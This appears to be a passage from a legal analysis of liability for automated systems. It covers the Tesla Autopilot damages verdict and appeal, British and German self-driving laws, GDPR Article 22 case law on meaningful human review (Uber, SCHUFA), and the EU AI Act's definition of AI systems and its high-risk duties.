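The jury first set compensatory damages for the whole harm at about $129 million, regardless of who had caused it. In Florida, each party at fault generally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed 33 percent of that sum. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages. These punish a defendant's own conduct rather than compensate for a loss, so McGee's share of the fault did not reduce them.

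| | Full amount | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

The amounts in headlines differed because some outlets reported the total damages, as in Ars Technica's *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict*, and others reported only the part Tesla had to pay, as in Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025).

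The difference of about $86 million is McGee's share. The plaintiffs cannot collect it from Tesla, and they receive from McGee only what he agreed to pay in the settlement. When the law divides fault this way, victims bear the loss if the driver cannot pay.

### The appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". It also objected to her letting the jury hear about other crashes, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report on the website CarComplaints. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

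Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and in July several outside groups filed briefs supporting the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, opposed what it called a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". On that view, a carmaker should not be liable for omitting a safeguard that the rest of the industry also omits. The plaintiffs could reply that a whole industry can be careless.

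Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the jury punishing Tesla so heavily after finding the driver primarily responsible. But a company can behave recklessly and still bear only a minority of the fault, so that share does not by itself rule out punitive damages. The appeals court will have to consider whether the evidence showed that Tesla was reckless.

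The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages would exceed the punitive damages the jury awarded, so the limit would help Tesla only if the court based it on the company's $42.6 million share. Punitive damages would then fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

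### How far the Level 2 label protected Tesla

The automation level may have had little effect on whom prosecutors charged. In Gardena, they charged the driver and not Tesla, as the car's Level 2 label would suggest. But prosecutors in the Uber case also charged the person in the driver's seat, although that car was Level 4 by design intent. In both cases, prosecutors could point to one person who had failed to watch the road. A case against either company would have rested on decisions about braking software, staffing or driver monitoring that many people had made over several years.

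In the Key Largo case, the driver's duty to supervise probably saved Tesla money, since it supported the argument that McGee was mostly at fault. The jury's division of fault cut the compensation Tesla owed by two-thirds. It is impossible to tell how much of that reduction was due to the Level 2 classification, because a driver who runs a stop sign at 62 miles per hour while looking for his phone would bear much of the blame even in a car with no automation.

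The label did not defeat the claim, because it describes only the driver's intended role. A jury deciding whether a design is defective can consider whether the product was reasonably safe when used by its actual users, including distracted ones. The label may even have helped the plaintiffs. If a car is safe only while its driver pays attention, a system that checks the driver's attention is an essential part of the design, and a name like "Autopilot" undermines that design.

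The label also did not limit the punitive damages, which make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. Those damages were based on Tesla's conduct, including what it had told the public about the system.

Tesla's strongest objection is that no carmaker would expect to pay if a driver using ordinary cruise control dropped a phone and hit someone. But ordinary cruise control leaves the steering to the driver, who soon notices if they stop steering, while Autopilot lets a driver look away for longer before anything goes wrong. Tesla also warned that the verdict would set back life-saving technology. This concern has some merit, because a manufacturer that must pay for its customers' recklessness may withhold features that prevent more crashes than they cause.

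Three cases are too few to show that civil juries generally hold manufacturers responsible. Only one reached a jury, and an appeals court may still overturn the verdict. The jury's figure of 33 percent is a judgement about fault, not a measurement of how much Autopilot contributed to the crash, so it offers little guidance for a case with a more careful driver or newer software.

Settlements keep further evidence from emerging. In September 2026, Tesla settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in California in which a Model S using Autopilot hit a fire engine, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026) reported that Tesla settled just before a jury could hear the case. The judge had already described the name "Autopilot" as misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, according to the Chinese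 news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). A trial could have tested whether a driver who believed Tesla's marketing bears less blame for failing to supervise the car. The terms of the settlement are confidential.

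## British and German laws that name who is responsible for a self-driving car

American prosecutors and jurors had no statute on automated driving that assigned responsibility for the deaths in Tempe, Gardena and Key Largo. Britain and Germany have tried to settle more of this in advance, with laws that define the roles and duties of the person in the driving seat and the company behind the car.

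### The British test

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car passes the "self-driving test" if its makers intend one of its features to drive it autonomously and the feature can do so safely and legally. The test therefore depends on intent, as SAE's levels do, as well as capability. A car travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention", so a feature that needs a driver to watch the road cannot pass, even if it drives well.

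"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The secretary of state must make these standards more specific in a statement of safety principles, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver meets, since the average driver is sometimes tired or distracted.

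The secretary of state applies the test, whereas manufacturers assign SAE levels to their own cars. A car that passes may receive an authorisation, which is listed on a public register. The authorisation identifies the self-driving feature, how people switch it on and off, and where and in what conditions it may drive. The law can therefore treat the same car as self-driving on a dry motorway and as an ordinary car everywhere else.

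Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which will probably be the manufacturer or the software developer. The entity is generally responsible for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test, and it must have a good reputation and sound finances. If the car commits a single traffic infraction, the secretary of state may suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

### The user-in-charge

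Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), creates a role between driver and passenger called the user-in-charge. This is a person in the car who could take control but is not controlling it while an authorised feature drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light during that time, the user-in-charge commits no offence.

In most other respects the user-in-charge still counts as the driver, so they need a licence and must be sober. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or a user who tampers with the equipment to make the feature work outside its authorised conditions. It is also an offence to switch the feature on when the car is in an obviously dangerous state.

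Once the car issues a "transition demand", a signal that the user must take control within a set period, the immunity lasts only until that period ends. The rules for authorisation must ensure that the user has long enough to prepare and take over, though the Act does not specify a number of seconds. They must also ensure that any lawful user, including one with a disability, can perceive the demand. The car must drive safely and legally throughout the period, give another alert when it ends, and deal safely with a user who still has not responded. A last-second handover like those NHTSA found with Autopilot would break these rules.

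Some features will need no user-in-charge, because nobody in the car has to be able to drive it. A licensed operator, which can be a company, will then be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Anyone who puts a driverless car on the road commits an offence unless it has both an authorised feature and a licensed operator. If the car kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

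### Insurance, marketing and the timetable

An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone else liable for the accident, such as the maker of defective software.

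The 2024 Act also reserves certain marketing terms for authorised cars, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. According to Pinsent Masons, another law firm, the government had not yet written the detailed regulations when the Act passed. The Act alone therefore does not settle whether a carmaker may sell a product called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in Britain.

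At the end of May 2026, the official text still marked Part 1 of the Act, which contains the test and the power to authorise cars, as not in force. Nobody can be a user-in-charge without an authorised car. Carrilho (2026), in a summary updated in September, reports that the government aims for implementation in 2027.

### Germany: a driver who may look away

Germany has had rules in force since 2017. Its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), treats "automated" driving (corresponding to Level 3) separately from "autonomous" driving (Level 4).

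A person who switches on an automated feature remains the legal driver even while the car steers itself. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay attentive enough to take back control without delay. They must do so when the car issues an alert, or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the feature no longer hold. For example, a driver who can see that the motorway ahead is flooded should not wait for an alert.

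The statute requires the car to recognise when it needs the driver and to signal this "with sufficient time to spare". The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets this and the other technical requirements. Before the law passed, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) criticised the draft in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2016) because it defined neither a timely request nor the "intended use" to which it limited drivers. The current text still does not specify a number of seconds. A fixed number might be too short at high speed and needlessly long in a traffic jam, but without one drivers cannot know in advance how quickly they must respond. A document published by the German parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag, explains that "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which must be judged case by case.

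In 2026 Germany replaced the phrase "highly or fully automated" with "automated" throughout these rules, without changing the driver's duties. The old phrase no longer matched international usage, according to the federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2026).

### Germany: a supervisor outside the car

A 2021 amendment to German law allows cars without a driver in approved operating areas. Each car must have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can switch off the autonomous function from outside and approve manoeuvres. For example, if a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must stop safely, propose the manoeuvre and send the supervisor data about the scene. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must not carry it out and must stop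 safely.

The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) states that the supervisor is "not a substitute for the driver" and need not watch constantly. The supervisor must approve a manoeuvre only if the car has signalled the need for one, the data allow the supervisor to judge the situation, and the manoeuvre is safe. These limits give the supervisor some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone. The safety operator in Tempe, by contrast, had to watch the road continuously.

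A victim who sues the supervisor must prove negligence. The car's holder, usually its owner, must buy liability insurance for the supervisor, according to the Library of Congress (2021). The holder must also maintain the car's systems and make sure someone carries out the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must assess the risks, secure the car against hacking and offer training.

Under Germany's *Road Traffic Act* (official English translation), a car's holder is liable for injuries the car causes, without any proof of fault, whether a person or the system is driving. The Act makes an exception for force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event. A software failure does not normally qualify, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The holder's liability for deaths and injuries in one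 accident is capped at €5 million, or €10 million if an automated or autonomous function caused the damage. A driver is also liable unless they can show that they were not at fault.

### A slow user and an injured cyclist

Suppose a car is approved to drive itself on an ordinary road. As it nears roadworks, it gives the user ten seconds to take over. She is watching a film and doesn't react for fourteen seconds. The car hits a cyclist and breaks his leg.

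In Britain, whether she could be prosecuted depends on when the car hit him. If it hit him at eight seconds, she was still immune because the ten seconds had not run out. The car should have driven safely throughout that time, so the secretary of state could suspend its authorisation.

The Act does not make the company guilty of careless driving in the user's place, although Pinsent Masons describes criminal liability in such a case as passing to the authorised self-driving entity. The main offences for companies concern false or withheld safety information. If the company had concealed tests in which the feature failed to detect cyclists near roadworks, it could be fined, and a senior manager who agreed to the concealment could go to prison. An aggravated offence, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, applies when concealment is followed by a death or serious injury. If the company had been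 honest, there might be nobody to prosecute for the cyclist's injury.

If the car hit the cyclist after twelve seconds, the user had lost her general immunity. Prosecutors could charge her with careless driving, or with causing serious injury by careless driving, but they would still have to prove the offence. The Act restores her immunity if the offence resulted from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response, for instance by stopping. She would need only enough evidence to raise this defence, and prosecutors would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The exception may protect many slow users, because a car that hits a cyclist while waiting for its user to respond has probably not dealt safely with the delay.

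If she had instead grabbed the wheel at the last moment and swerved into him, she would have been driving from then on. She would still be protected if the collision resulted from the position the car had put her in and she drove as well as a careful and competent driver could be expected to in the circumstances.

German law has no such ten-second immunity. Whether the collision came after eight seconds or twelve, the court would ask whether the driver had culpably hesitated. Prosecutors could charge her with negligently causing bodily injury, but would have to show that a faster response would have prevented the injury. German criminal law does not apply to companies, so to prosecute anyone at the manufacturer, prosecutors would have to find an individual whose negligence caused the crash.

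The cyclist's compensation depends much less on these details. In Britain, the car's insurer pays under the 2018 Act if the car was driving itself, and under ordinary motor insurance if the user had taken over and driven carelessly. In Germany, the holder is liable either way, and the cyclist can claim directly from the holder's insurer. Neither insurer can refuse to pay the part of the damages attributed to the software. By contrast, the victims in the Key Largo case could not collect the driver's two-thirds share from Tesla.

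The insurer may still be unable to make the manufacturer pay. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste report that German insurers' claims against manufacturers often fail because software faults are hard to prove and access to the car's data is limited. Car owners may then pay for the manufacturer's mistake through their premiums.

### What Mercedes-Benz promised

Only two Level 3 systems had German approval by April 2026. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot could drive at up to 95 kilometres per hour in the right-hand lane of a motorway when following another vehicle. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 was limited to 60 kilometres per hour. Each added around €6,000 to the price of the car.

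In 2022, American motoring journalists reported that Mercedes-Benz would accept legal responsibility for the car while Drive Pilot was on. This would change less than it seems to for an accident in Germany, because the holder's insurer has to compensate the victim anyway and the manufacturer is already liable for defects. A company also cannot release a driver from a statutory duty or from prosecution. The promise would be most valuable to the insurer, if it meant that Mercedes-Benz would reimburse claims without proof of a software fault, but a general statement to the press probably does not commit the company to that.

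The German rules have applied to few cars so far. Mercedes-Benz announced in January 2026 that its new flagship, the S-Class, would not have Level 3 for the time being. BMW soon dropped it from its own flagship, the 7 Series, and both companies returned to Level 2 systems. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste attribute the decisions to high costs and weak demand. BMW mentioned the expensive sensors and computers, and the few situations in which drivers could use the system. Nobody has published how many cars had it. No Level 4 vehicle had an ordinary operating permit in Germany by late April, although several cities were running trials.

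### The choice to stay at Level 2

These laws deal only with manufacturers that overstate a car's autonomy. In Britain, a car will be legally self-driving only if an official is satisfied that it can drive safely without anyone watching, whatever its manufacturer claims. But neither country requires a manufacturer to seek that status, so it can design a capable feature, tell customers to supervise it, and leave them with the full responsibilities of a driver.

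The British Act may even make that choice more attractive. A company that applies for authorisation takes on continuing responsibility for the car's safety and exposes itself and its managers to the information offences. Those offences cover only companies that are regulated under the Act or are trying to be. They would not cover a letter like the ones Tesla sent to California's regulator, arguing that its product needed no permit.

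Manufacturers that apply can offer customers a car that legally lets them look away from the road. Mercedes-Benz and BMW apparently found too few buyers who would pay enough for that. Their retreat shows that a clear legal framework was not enough to keep Level 3 on sale. It does not show that liability drove them out, since neither company gave it as a reason.

German law limits two ways a company could move from a supervised product to an unsupervised one. A manufacturer may build in an automated function that international rules do not yet cover, but nobody may activate it on public roads without special permission from the Federal Motor Transport Authority. Testing or developing automated functions on public roads also requires a permit and a reliable driver who monitors the car constantly. The statute does not directly address whether a company is testing or developing such functions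 when it refines its software using customers' supervised journeys, but a regulator could ask. Widen and Koopman raised a similar question about Tesla.

Whether a car is classed as automated or supervised matters more to victims in Britain than in Germany. In Germany, the car's holder is liable without fault in both cases, so the cyclist would be paid by the same route. In Britain, the 2018 Act does not cover people hit by supervised cars, so the cyclist would have to show that the driver was careless or the product defective. If the software made the car swerve too suddenly for an attentive driver to correct, the claim against the driver would fail, and the cyclist would have to prove that the manufacturer's software was defective.

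## "Solely automated" decisions in European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts decisions made by software alone. A company that uses software to refuse loans or dismiss workers can add a person to the process and claim that the article does not apply, much as a carmaker can stay outside the rules for self-driving cars by requiring its customers to supervise. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out how much that person must do.

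### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling someone's contract has a legal effect. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision the article covers. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's reliability, health or performance at work.

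Although the text describes a right, nobody has to invoke it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests;
- the person has explicitly consented.

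The duties fall mainly on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. A controller relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. It must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

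Article 22's protection depends on the word "solely". In the earlier bank example, the article applies if the program sends the refusal itself. If a clerk first presses a button to confirm the refusal, then on a literal reading the prohibition no longer applies, and the applicant loses the right to have someone reconsider her case. She can still use her general GDPR rights to get a copy of her data and have the record of her repaid debt corrected, but the bank does not have to reopen the refusal.

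Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends heavily on when a human is involved. A bank that automates its refusals and has an employee review them on request must comply with it, while a bank that has the same employee sign off on each refusal before it is issued may not have to. This distinction makes sense if the employee considers each case, because a mistake caught before the refusal does no harm, but it makes much less sense if the employee approves refusals without considering them.

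### When a human counts

European regulators rejected the literal reading in guidelines they finalised in 2018. The Dutch data protection authority quotes the guidelines in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025): "the controller cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement." Oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

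According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch authority published its document for consultation in March 2025 to give organisations more concrete tests, and issued final guidance that July. The consultation text is a set of questions rather than a checklist, and the answers depend on the kind of decision.

Its criteria for a review are how long reviewers usually have, how serious the decision is, and whether reviewers have a daily quota. It sets no minimum time. The bank's clerk, who has 300 refusals to confirm in eight hours, would do badly on all three criteria.

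Reviewers also need authority they can use in practice. In one of the document's examples, a manager receives an automated warning about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has flagged the wrong person, but nobody has told the manager how to correct it. In a real case from Polish employment offices, staff could change the profile that an algorithm gave to an unemployed person, but they seldom did. Their handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and a trainer told some of them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The Dutch authority concludes that organisations should check the quality of reviewers' work without punishing them for mistakes.

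The tests on information concern what a reviewer can know that the software does not. A warehouse system might flag an employee for clocking in late, when a supervisor would quickly see that the employee had been at the dentist. The authority warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to consider further facts. Reviewers should also understand in general terms how the algorithm reaches its results. A risk score of 0.5 on its own is little help, and a screen that opens with "potential fraudster" may influence reviewers before they read anything else.

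Working conditions can undermine a review that otherwise seems adequate. The authority cites research on content moderators who were poorly paid and had a few seconds for each post, and it asks whether reviewers can get support from colleagues or a confidential adviser. It also describes an intermediary who instructs reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. Such an instruction influences their conclusions even if they have plenty of time and full access to the file.

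An organisation can test its reviewers by counting how often they reject the software's output, though the authority treats this only as a starting point. A low figure could mean that the reviewers are passive or that the software is usually right. If the software is wrong in 2 percent of cases, even a perfect reviewer will reject only 2 percent. The authority also suggests deliberately inserting wrong outputs, which is a more informative test. If 50 are inserted, a reviewer who catches 45 is clearly checking, while one who catches five probably isn't.

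### What Uber's reviewers did

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal judged a real review process in April 2023, when it decided three cases drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. In one, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud.

Uber argued that people had made these decisions. Its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, internal protocols required the team to analyse other facts in addition to the software's information. The district court had accepted in 2021 that humans were involved.

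The appeal court looked for evidence of what the team had done. Three of the drivers had received messages that gave no specific details of the fraud, and there was no evidence that Uber had contacted them or heard their side. Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the outcome. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the team worked in Kraków and that Uber did not show that its checks were much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the deactivation permanent. It held that the three decisions were solely automated and that Uber had broken Article 22.

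The fourth driver lost. He did not dispute that Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and the court found it plausible that a human had intervened. An interview is good evidence that someone considered facts the software did not have, but weaker evidence that the interviewer could have reached a different result. A company could satisfy a careless court by phoning each driver and reading from a script.

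Uber's use of two reviewers and a written protocol might have put the decisions outside Article 22 on a literal reading. But the court gave these arrangements little weight without evidence of how the reviewers had handled these particular drivers.

The cases also covered how the companies matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated fraud scores. Both companies argued that explaining their algorithms would expose trade secrets. Metikoš, a legal scholar, writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) that the court held this did not justify withholding everything, and ordered the companies to disclose the main factors and their relative weight in general terms. According to WageIndicator, the information about Ola's decisions had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons or challenge them.

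The drivers did not get their information promptly after winning. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber has since been fined €825 million over automated decisions, a fine that Rijo (2026) links to Article 22 in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Uber both built and used the system. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, points out that Article 22 does not divide duties between developers and deployers, a division central to the EU's AI Act.

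### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

At Uber, the software and the reviewers belonged to the same company. In lending, one company often calculates a credit score and another decides how to use it, so each can say the other is responsible.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided on contracts. When the regional data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, OQ went to court, and the German judges referred the question to the CJEU.

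The CJEU held in December 2023 that when SCHUFA produced a credit score, that was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, and a score with that much influence significantly affected the applicant.

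The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not require SCHUFA to explain its logic, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. They could ask the bank, but the bank would generally not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Suppose the bank in the earlier example buys its scores from an outside agency, and a loan officer signs each refusal after glancing at the number. Before the SCHUFA judgment, the bank could argue that its officer had made the decision, and the agency could argue that it had only supplied information. Under the judgment, the agency has itself made a decision about the applicant with no human involved, so it needs one of the three exceptions and must explain the logic if she asks. The agency can no longer rely on the officer's signature, though the signature may still help the bank. The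 judgment therefore moves the duty to the agency, which knows how the score works.

Scoring can still be lawful under this ruling, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The German judges had serious doubts about the relevant provision because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

The judgment also leaves the meaning of "strongly" unclear. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another investigates each of them and refuses 60. The agency makes the same calculation for both, but the score is clearly a decision at the first bank and may not be one at the second. The agency might not know that the banks use the score differently.

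The agency chose the factors and profits from the result. It can also ask its customers how they use its scores and set conditions in its contracts. These facts weigh against the objection that it is unfair to make a company's duties depend on how its customers behave. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* observes that the ruling extends Article 22 to service providers that generate a score or probability for someone else. This could include companies that score tenants or job applicants, if their customers usually follow the score.

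### Britain writes the test into statute

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The British statute thus includes a test that European regulators had put only in guidelines.

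The Act also softens the consequences of meeting the definition. The law used to prohibit solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new approach as "allow-with-safeguards". Companies may now make most such decisions if they inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. A British bank therefore has less reason to add a clerk to the process, because it can automate openly and review refusals when customers object. Applicants lose the protection of the general prohibition, so more of them will have to complain before a human considers their case.

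The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. Under *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), a reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
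- take account of the relevant data and factors.

The reviewer must do this for every decision, before the company applies it. If a lender checks one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen are solely automated. If a bank sets credit limits automatically and a person looks at a case only when the customer complains, the original decision has no meaningful human involvement. Human involvement is meaningful when a human resources manager reviews the attendance data before warning an employee about lateness.

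People who only design the system or enter the data do not count as reviewers. Crootof and colleagues were right that engineers influence every outcome, but engineers do so before anyone knows whose case the system will decide. The ICO makes an exception for software that applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The bank could not rely on this exception by arguing that its managers decided every case when they chose a cut-off of 60, because the program still has to evaluate each applicant to produce a score.

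The regulator's guidance on automated decisions was still a draft when the consultation closed in May, and *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), published on 13 November, described it as forthcoming. Whatever its final wording, many companies may believe the rules do not apply to them. The regulator's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (ICO, 2026), reports that only 1 percent of British businesses handling digital personal data, and 10 percent of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. Many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead.

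The ICO infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems keep some human involvement. This inference goes further than the evidence, since the legal test requires meaningful involvement and the companies classified themselves. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO warned in separate work on recruitment that employers would need a wider range of safeguards than its evidence suggested they had.

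### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of digital reforms. The amendment would rewrite Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. At present, a company that relies on this exception can be challenged on whether automation was necessary.

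The proposal keeps the word "solely", so courts would still have to decide whether a reviewer's involvement was meaningful. As in Britain, though, a lender that can automate decisions openly has less to gain from a nominal human reviewer. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the amendment, which does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

### Who has the evidence

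A test of meaningful involvement is hard for an outsider to use. An applicant rejected by a bank sees only a letter, perhaps with an employee's name on it, while the bank knows how long the employee spent on her file, what was on the screen and how often employees depart from the system's recommendation. If she has to prove that the review was a formality, the bank can win by disclosing little of this information.

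The GDPR's accountability principle is meant to prevent this. A controller must be able to demonstrate that it processes data lawfully, so it can be expected to have evidence that its reviewers do more than confirm what the software recommends. The Dutch authority wants organisations to use an impact assessment to record how much and when humans are involved, and the ICO wants them to record how a human took part in each decision.

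It is less clear how the accountability duties affect the burden of proof in a lawsuit. Dutch civil procedure normally requires the party asserting a fact to prove it. In slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a law professor asks whether the duties partly reverse that burden. In the deactivation case, the lack of evidence counted against Uber because the company could not explain what its reviewers had contributed. But a company that has learned from the case will keep better records, and it can easily add a log entry reading "reviewed by a member of staff".

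People can also use their right of access to find out what happened, but the Amsterdam court limited the right to an explanation of the logic to solely automated decisions. The applicant needs information to show that the clerk's review was only a formality, yet the bank can refuse to explain the program because the clerk took part. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can be crucial even when a human formally decides, and notes that in 2020 the Austrian regulator ordered an explanation in a case that was not fully automated.

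People have a right to see their own data whether or not a decision was solely automated, and using it can help show whether a person was involved. In *Pankki S* (2023), the CJEU held that a bank's customer could learn when and why employees had consulted his data, but not normally who they were. If nobody opened the applicant's file before the bank refused her, that record would seriously weaken the claim that a person had considered it, though a record that someone opened the file would not show whether they read it.

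Drivers have gone further by pooling the data they obtained. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarizes a class action against Uber over automated pay and ride allocation. The claimants' economists used such data to estimate that 48 percent of the Dutch drivers in their sample had come to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These figures are preliminary, the claimants paid for them, and Uber may argue that earnings fell for other reasons. They are evidence of significant effects, but they do not show whether a human was involved in the decisions. Human involvement may hardly need proving for fares, because no company could plausibly claim that an employee reviews the price of every ride. The question matters much more for dismissals and loan refusals, which are few enough for someone to have reviewed each one.

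In those cases regulators are better placed than the individual, because they can demand logs and procedures and interview the reviewers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, has chosen automated recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. An inspector, unlike a single applicant, could ask an employer for a month of rejections and check how many took a recruiter only a few seconds.

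## The EU AI Act: autonomy, human oversight and liability

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes its strictest duties according to a system's purpose. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk purpose, whoever makes the final decision. If a bank's staff properly review each refusal, the bank can stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but its scoring program is still subject to the AI Act's strictest duties.

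### A low bar for autonomy

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate ..." and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment but does not have to.

The Act's definition refers to "varying levels" of autonomy but, unlike SAE's scale, doesn't divide them into steps. According to recital 12, in the Act's preamble, autonomy means "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition treat only systems that depend on full manual human involvement as lacking autonomy. A program that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it generates the output by itself, so software that only advises a loan officer meets the autonomy requirement.

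The word "infers" excludes more software than "autonomy" does. Recital 12 leaves out systems that only execute rules written by people. A bank program that refuses loans to anyone earning less than €20,000 would therefore probably not be an AI system, although no human takes part in the refusal. A trained model that suggests a score to a loan officer would be an AI system.

### Duties that depend on use

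An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a machine, or is itself such a product, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education, credit, policing, migration and justice. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

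The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk under Annex III, because it does not change what the system is for. Once a system is high-risk, the law requires human oversight, among other things. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), but does not appear to have done so by early December.

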